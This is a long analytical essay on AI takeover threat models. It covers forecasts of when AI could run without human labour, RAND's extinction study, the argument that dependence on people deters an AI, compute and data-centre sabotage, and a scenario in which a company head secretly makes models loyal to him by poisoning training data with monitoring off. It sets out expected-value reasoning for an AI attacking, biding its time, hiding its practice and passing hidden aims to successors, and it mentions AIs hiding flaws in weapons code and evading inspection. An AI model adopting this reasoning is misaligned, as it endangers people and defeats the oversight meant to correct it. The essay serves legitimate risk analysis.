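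The last stage is growth by many orders of magnitude. The AIs would run out of one material or source of power after another and need to find substitutes. They would also have to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and with rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science far beyond what people know, and that the AIs might end up running inside microscopic machines that are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

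She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. This is partly because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, with rules, habits and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few people still working are essential.

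In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides that period by asking how much output an industry would lose if all its people vanished. So far, every major industry would lose all of it. Without farm workers, for example, combine harvesters would sit idle. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when its machines can produce anything by themselves, however badly. At parity, losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people. At supremacy, it would produce more without people, as is already true of winning chess games cheaply.

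Cotra applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power that AI needs. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy, though she guesses that today's agents would still get stuck within weeks working alone. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Production would come afterwards. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in production, so its timing depends largely on how quickly gains in research lead to working mines and factories.

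### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks AI will stop needing humans very slowly, if at all. He and Cotra compared forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. She again gives better-than-even odds that it will happen within ten years. He gives less than a 10% chance within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

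Lee's forecast comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well enough that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. Lee therefore expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

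Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with existing robots. Cotra suspects that the bodies are mostly good enough and the software isn't, as was the case with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers still lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual answer, that robots can make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for poor vision with lasers and radar.

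Lee doesn't think robots' bad hands would be an insurmountable problem, because if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about repairs. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth having. Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but said that reliability doesn't improve as predictably. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

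Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, and the robots never wear out. There will be about 10 million robots after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. Cotra thinks that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling is about enough for her forecast but far too little for Lee's. In *AI 2027*, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. To reach that rate from 10,000 a year at the end of 2026, production would have to double about every ten weeks.

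Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on that work, because automating it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning that it can start a new job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automation would be so profitable, since a factory without people would save salaries but might not run any faster. Cotra and Collier reply that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, and attempts to make them in America run short of trained staff.

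Collier also asked about the thousands of components further back in the supply chain, whose production nobody may have much reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle that work, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. That is a fair description of what happened with text, but the robots don't exist yet and may not develop the same way.

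Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI population keeps itself going with a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. People climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces, and a robot that can do 99% of a job still needs someone there for the last 1%. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people filling the gaps. Lee still thought this was far too few people, but wouldn't give a figure. As an illustration, an AI economy that drew on 20,000 mines, ports, plants and power stations, with only 50 people at each,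 would need a million people.

Lee and Cotra both allow that a superintelligence might skip humanoids and invent tiny self-copying machines with some of the abilities of living cells. Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but not one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird, and he thinks a substitute for the human body might take decades of new research. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on such machines, and much of the gap between their forecasts seems to come from this possibility. Lee's comparisons with delivery robots and taxis are persuasive if you expect AI to remain about as clever as people, but less so if AI far surpasses people within a few years and has the rest of the decade to work on robotic hands.

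Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Both would track the number of humanoids and how well they work, and Lee would pay special attention to their price and how easy they are to repair. If specialised robots multiply but humanoids don't, he will take it as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation that took over more of the work. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, which Lee didn't dispute.

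### The argument that dependence protects people

If an AI would stop working without people, it seems to have a good reason not to kill them. The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI needs inputs that only people can supply at present.
2. If people died, the AI would break down before it could replace those inputs.
3. The AI knows this.
4. The AI has aims that it can achieve only if it keeps running.

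A study by RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, supports the first two. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, tells the story in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

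They concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The third method, releasing certain industrial gases, was more effective than they expected. A few hundred million tons, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet too hot to live on.

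The study found that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, hide what it was doing while persuading people to help, and keep running without people to maintain it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

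This last requirement is weaker than Cotra's self-sufficiency. An AI that only had to hunt down survivors would need to last a few years, perhaps on stored fuel and spare parts, without making any chips. An AI that used the gases might not need to last even that long, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years whether or not any machine is running. According to The Sociable, the report lists only three minimum capabilities for that scenario, and survival without people isn't one of them. If an AI didn't care whether it survived, its dependence on people would do little to protect them.

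AI Impacts addresses the third and fourth premises in an essay arguing that murdering all humans would be suicide for the AI. One objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to run everything itself. AI Impacts answers that the AI couldn't be sure without trying. Most people have good hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade. An AI that killed everyone first and practised afterwards would be risking its future on untested skills. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, since a chip factory is much harder to hide than an intention.

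The essay acknowledges that an AI might have no long-term goals and so might not mind dooming itself, but such an AI would have less reason to seek power. That is true of most goals, though a few people kill others and themselves, and the essay accepts that an AI could do the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also showed that an AI may give up its own run when it thinks this helps the group.

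A commenter on the essay complained that it never considers the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so misses some obvious ways around the obstacles. *R.U.R.* offers a different warning, because its robots kill the people who know how to make robots without first checking whether they can do it themselves. The third premise requires an AI that understands its own supply chain better than most people understand theirs, and an overconfident AI could destroy both humanity and itself.

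### Rebuilding, waiting and keeping people at work

Some people doubt the second premise. Suppose everyone dies tomorrow, leaving one very capable AI that runs on a solar-powered chip and controls two robots. The electricity grid fails within days, but the AI doesn't need it. The robots break into houses and data centres and bring back more chips, solar panels and car batteries, and each load lets the AI run another copy of itself or build another robot. Making new chips might take decades, but the AI would have that much time. It could also use a simpler method than today's chipmakers, who care about cost. Drawing circuits with an electron beam is extremely slow, but the equipment is far easier to build than the optical machines that chip factories now use.

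This is harder than it sounds, though not impossible. A powerful AI chip uses about 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip needs about ten panels and many batteries. The most capable models now run on several chips, so one copy would need a small field of panels. If ten million existing chips survived and 10% of those still working failed each year, about 1.2 million would still work after twenty years. The two robots are the weak point, because at first they have only each other for repairs.

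A cautious AI would not choose to start this way, but one that expected people to shut it down might, because dependence deters an AI only when it has something to lose by attacking. If such an AI thinks it has a 5% chance of surviving under human control and a 10% chance of rebuilding from the ruins, attacking is the better bet, even though it would probably fail.

An AI with more time could wait until people had built what it needed. A separate RAND paper warns that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Companies would have built and tested those robots for ordinary commercial reasons, so the AI wouldn't have to give itself away by practising. In *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until the robot factories are running before they kill people. Waiting is risky, however, because companies replace their models every few months. An AI with unusual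 aims may be gone long before the robots arrive, unless it can pass those aims on to its successors.

Critics of the RAND study argue that it asked the wrong question, because it is possible to rule people without killing them. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the army surrendered the next day. The occupiers needed Dutch railwaymen and engineers, most of whom went on working. An AI that won control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to become self-sufficient. It might then cause extinction without making it a goal, if its industry went on heating and polluting the planet and nobody could tell it to stop. RAND's first requirement fits this case much less well than it fits an attack on a world that people still run.

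People whose labour an AI needs could refuse to work, but refusing can be hard. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and stopped food shipments to the western cities, and around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. Slaveholders in the American South depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, yet kept control of them for more than two centuries. Many of an AI's workers might also not know whom to strike against, or might prefer to keep the power on for their own families.

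An AI that needed tens of millions of skilled workers would have to keep most of a modern society going, including its food supply, schools, hospitals and free time. If it needed only a thousand, it could hold them captive. Cotra therefore regards the drop to thousands or hundreds as the dangerous point, because an AI could then find enough people through coercion or by recruiting willing defectors. She also accepts that AIs could be firmly in control of the world while people still did essential physical work, so she doesn't think anyone should wait for AIs to become fully self-sufficient before taking precautions. In the debate with Lee, she asked for a detailed map of everything it takes to keep AI running, with a count of the people at each step, so that someone could track the total from year to year.

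## Control through computing power

An AI's chips limit how much it can think, even if it has all the electricity and technicians it needs. If AI comes to do most of the world's research, planning and fighting, whoever has the most compute may be able to decide what happens to everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument about states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A country's strength used to depend on its wealth and population. But a large collection of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so they expect power to depend on how good a country's AI is and how many chips the country has to run it. The same reasoning applies to a company, or to an AI that has escaped from one.

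### Copies, speed and successors

The number of copies of an AI that can run at once is the total compute divided by the compute each copy needs. Suppose one side has 60 units of compute, the other has 40, and each copy needs one unit. The larger side can then run 60 copies and the smaller side 40. If the smaller side halves the compute each of its copies needs, it can run 80 copies on the same chips and outnumber the larger side.

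Compute also limits how fast the copies run. An owner can often use extra hardware to increase speed, so 60 units of hardware might run 60 copies at normal speed or very roughly 30 at double speed. Extra speed helps more than extra copies when each step of a job depends on the one before.

Training a successor also takes compute. If it takes 120 unit-months, the larger side can finish in two months and the smaller side in three, but only by using all their compute. That would leave none for running copies, so every owner has to decide how to divide it between using today's AI and building the next one. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

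Counting units is a simplification because a copy of an AI also needs memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What a month's lead is worth

Scenarios usually measure a lead in months, but the same lead is a larger advantage when progress is faster. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so halving the compute needed to run each copy of an AI doubles effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a side that is *m* months ahead has *g*<sup>*m*/12</sup> times as much as its rival.

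| Growth in a year | One month ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.21 times as much | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 1.47 times | 10 times |
| 1,000-fold | 1.78 times | 32 times |

A one-month lead means having about 21% more effective computing power if that power grows tenfold a year, and 78% more if it grows a thousandfold. Tenfold may not be far from the recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its hardware in each of 2024 and 2025, so its software would only have had to become 2.5 times as efficient each year to reach tenfold growth. Thousandfold growth might be possible if AI took over AI research, but nobody has seen growth close to that rate.

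Neither lead is obviously decisive. If the chance of winning a conflict were proportional to effective compute, a 21% advantage would give the leader a 55% chance and a 78% advantage would give it 64%. In some contests, a small edge matters much more. F. W. Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled air combat during the First World War, found that when every fighter can shoot at any enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. In his model, 60 copies would wipe out 40 equally good ones and still have about 45 left, but nobody knows whether a fight between AIs would work that way.

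What the leader can do with the month matters more. If the leader can break into its rival's data centres and stay there, the rival may never catch up. If it can only do slightly better research, the rival will have the same results a month later, or sooner if it steals them.

### Hardware in three stories

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind's location in the galaxy limits how well it can think. Near the centre, even human intelligence fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where real artificial intelligence can't exist. Machines work better farther out, and superintelligences called Powers live at the edge. Human researchers wake an ancient and hostile Power, the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations. No one manages to outthink it, but the heroes stop it with an old device that spreads the Slow Zone over its part of the galaxy, leaving it unable to think. This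 also ruins countless innocent civilisations whose ships and computers can't work in the Slow Zone.

Vinge is right that an AI's ability depends on its hardware as well as its software, since the same program can be brilliant on one machine and useless on another. He also illustrates well how hard it is to combine hardware. The novel's doglike aliens, the Tines, are intelligent only in small packs that think together using sound. A single Tine is little cleverer than a dog, and a large crowd can't think coherently because the sounds interfere. Real chips are easier to combine, though companies do spend a lot on connecting them. The zones are misleading in one respect, because they are laws of nature, while real limits come from factories, power stations and export rules, which can all change within a few years.

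Stross's *Accelerando* is about what happens when nothing limits the demand for compute. Automated companies and minds descended from humans take the inner planets apart to turn them into processors, and the remaining people move out towards Saturn. These people are in much the same position as Hawking's ants, displaced because something else can use the matter they live on more profitably, not because of a war. The minds in the novel's star-sized Matrioshka brains mostly stay at home because connections to other stars are too slow for them.

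The arithmetic behind *Accelerando* is less absurd than it sounds. AI chips already use tens of gigawatts, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If total use started at 40 gigawatts and doubled at that rate, after about 18 years (22 doublings) it would equal the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after 44 years it would equal the Sun's whole output. Growth will slow long before then unless someone invents the novel's self-copying mining machines.

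Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, keeps much closer to existing hardware in the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (2022). An experiment at a big technology company produces a model trained on much writing about AI, including a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The model begins to act as if it were that AI. It escapes, steals cryptocurrency and spreads to hacked and rented computers. The story links to real research that supports many of these steps.

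Gwern's story correctly treats escape as only the beginning, because a stolen copy can't do anything without chips to run on. But it probably makes getting those chips too easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Holding it takes 13 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of compute, at 80 gigabytes each. It would take 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, and home internet connections are far too slow to link them well. An AI that rented 2,000 H100s could run about 150 copies of itself, while OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could, very roughly, have run more than 130,000. This difference is a good reason for an AI to stay inside a company, or to let a rival with plenty of chips steal it, as Agent-4 does in the three-company scenario.

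### When more compute doesn't help

Better algorithms are the most obvious way for a weaker side to catch up, as in the example where 40 units support 80 copies. They also tend to spread more easily than chips, because employees change jobs, companies publish papers and spies steal files. But if both sides adopt the same improvement, the larger one still has 50% more copies than the smaller one. Finding more efficient algorithms also takes compute, so a shortage of chips slows the search. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than the final training of its models.

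Extra copies are also less useful when they have to wait for one another. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about ordinary computers in 1967. Suppose a tenth of a project has to happen one step at a time, while any number of copies can share the rest. Then 40 copies finish the project 8.2 times as fast as one copy, and 60 copies finish it 8.7 times as fast, so 50% more compute adds only about 7% more speed. Using some of the extra compute to run the copies faster would help, but only with the parts of the project that consist of thinking.

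Many projects also depend on events outside the computer. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see whether patients recover, and builders of a chip factory have to wait for concrete to set. Sixty copies of an AI would get the result of a six-month trial no sooner than forty would. They may plan better and need fewer trials, but nobody knows how much time this would save. Extra compute should help most with work that is nearly all software, such as hacking, persuasion and some AI research. An AI that wanted to take over would probably need these skills first.

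Compute also gives its owner little power over the future if it is used to choose advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI. A government or company that could redirect it to that purpose would gain a great deal without waiting for new chips to be made.

### Data centres as targets

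Unlike algorithms, data centres are large and can't move. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out the fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, for the claim that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the services affected included banking and payments. So a drone can shut down a data centre, but it may also shut down services that people need, a bit like the device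 in Vinge's novel.

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. A state that races to build superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control of it, which leaves other states at its mercy. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop it. They could secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its computers over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every great power knows this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give one another some insight into them.

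A policy of sabotaging rivals' AI projects makes permanent the preventive attack that the bargaining theory of war predicts when power is about to shift suddenly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas AI improves gradually and out of sight, so a rival may not know when to act. It also can't be confident that sabotage would do more than delay the project.

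The delay depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose an attack halves the leader's effective compute, which then keeps growing at the old rate. If it grows tenfold a year, the leader recovers in 3.6 months, and if it grows a thousandfold a year, in about five weeks. The real delay could be longer, since even a fast company needs a year or more to build a large data centre. But the attack wouldn't destroy the AI itself, because its weights fit on a few hard drives and the company would have copies elsewhere. A rival would have to keep attacking, which would be hard to distinguish from war.

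Still, a delay of a few months could be enough if the two sides are close. An attacker only one month behind would take the lead, and then have to worry about being sabotaged itself. Occasional sabotage would achieve little against a leader that is years ahead. The Iranian strikes are evidence that states will attack data centres, but because they took place in a war that had already begun, they aren't evidence that the threat of an attack would deter anyone.

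Deterrence could also make an AI takeover harder to stop. A government that fears bombing has reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and keep backups. If its AI then turned out to have aims of its own, those same protections would make it hard for the government to switch the AI off.

### Who has the chips in late 2026

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

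The companies that build the best-known models don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The table gives estimates of chip use at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
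| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. This doesn't look like the world of *AI 2027*, where one company has about 20% of all AI compute and a clear lead. But these figures are nearly a year old, and OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

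The largest sites are growing very quickly. These are the top five by power in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1.48 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 0.82 |
| Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1.02 |
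| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 0.77 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 0.77 |

Earlier in the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The estimates come partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the ranking is approximate. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

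China has nothing close to this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for the whole country, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one from counting chips and the other from counting the work they do. If those estimates still hold, Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much compute as all of China.

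American export controls explain part of the gap, though the United States has repeatedly changed them. It imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a good chip but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the controls, formally switched in January from presuming it would refuse exports of such chips to reviewing them case by case. By the end of May, the US government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

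Chinese companies have also found ways around the rules. They rent chips in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia. Chips rented abroad provide about 24% of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips provide another 22%. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, takes both figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to an indictment, an American official who came to check some servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse was shown dummies with stickers peeled off the real ones, which had gone to China.

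In November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. A new rule requires a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives these companies access to computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or drop them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but some of the Chinese companies that use these systems also build advanced AI, so officials will have to work out what the chips are being used for. Mint reports that the number of export officers abroad will rise from eight last year to only 20 by the end of this year.

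If the rule works, American companies may rent the chips that Chinese companies would have used, which would widen the gap in computing power by twice the amount transferred. For example, if one side has 60 units and the other has 40, moving 10 units to the larger side widens the gap from 20 to 40. Researchers in both countries estimate that American AI models are about six months ahead, and the new rule should lengthen that lead. This kind of power shift makes an early conflict look attractive to Chinese leaders who believe that compute decides the future.

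### Whose control?

America's 72% share of the compute is a poor guide to who decides how it is used. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Anthropic trains models on them, and the government can restrict who else may use them. An AI that ran the data centre's software might have more practical control than any of the three. A useful test of control is to ask who could stop a particular job within hours, and whether anyone else would notice if they didn't.

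The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is about a person who exploits this uncertainty. It uses the dates of *AI 2027*, but its AIs have the goals that developers give them. In July 2027, the head of OpenBrain fears that the government is about to take his company from him. AI already does most of the company's research, with few people watching, and he has a private version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He asks whether it could make the company's future models secretly loyal to him.

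In August he pretends to be investigating spies and persuades a few submissive employees to give him the necessary access. With the monitoring off, copies of Agent-3 alter the training data for Agent-4, which then appears to follow the company's rules but serves him. The government soon sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but this comes too late, because Agent-4 passes its loyalty to him on to its successor, Agent-5.

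Compute matters most in early 2028, when Agent-5 and the committee lobby the government to combine all American AI compute in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Agent-5 ends up running in every data centre. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and have their own AIs examine it, but those AIs are too weak to find anything. Agent-5 later hides flaws in the code of autonomous weapons and quietly improves its master's reputation on social media. Its master doesn't need a coup, because one of his allies becomes president and he rules through the president, as the shoguns once ruled Japan in the emperor's name.

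Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, if the world avoids an AI takeover. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 times these figures, or 1.4% to 14%. The range is only the spread of guesses within one small team. They would give a higher probability if a small group of plotters also counted.

The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but can't reliably check which goals it has. The project admits that these assumptions are in tension and thinks the first may well be false. The scenario also assumes that one company has a commanding lead, which the figures for 2025 don't support, and that its head wants to rule. People in the industry don't consider the last assumption far-fetched. In emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever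 warned that the company's structure could let one person become a dictator.

A sensible plotter might also hesitate because he cannot tell, until the end, whether an AI is serving him or using him. An early example is Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which the master of a great city has an inventor give a robot the face of a woman the workers trust, so that it can mislead them. The robot seems to obey, but the inventor has secretly told it to ruin the master.

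Most famous films about AI takeover teach audiences to watch for a machine that disobeys. *Metropolis* is an exception, as are novels like Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, where an elite rules by computer. In Kastner's scenario, no machine disobeys the man it serves. Firmer human control over AI, the remedy that films suggest, would suit him because he is the human in control. Someone who knew only *The Terminator* would probably be relieved to hear that Agent-5 was completely loyal and might not ask whom it was loyal to.

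The omission in films does harm if it keeps governments from taking fairly simple precautions, though films aren't to blame for the whole problem, because people worried about dictators long before they worried about robots. The AI Futures Project wants companies to monitor their own staff, including the head of the company, in a way that nobody can switch off alone. It also wants the AIs that employees use internally to follow the same written rules as the public ones, and it wants no single person or AI to understand the entire security system. The project expects these measures to be considerably easier than preventing AIs from having harmful aims of their own.
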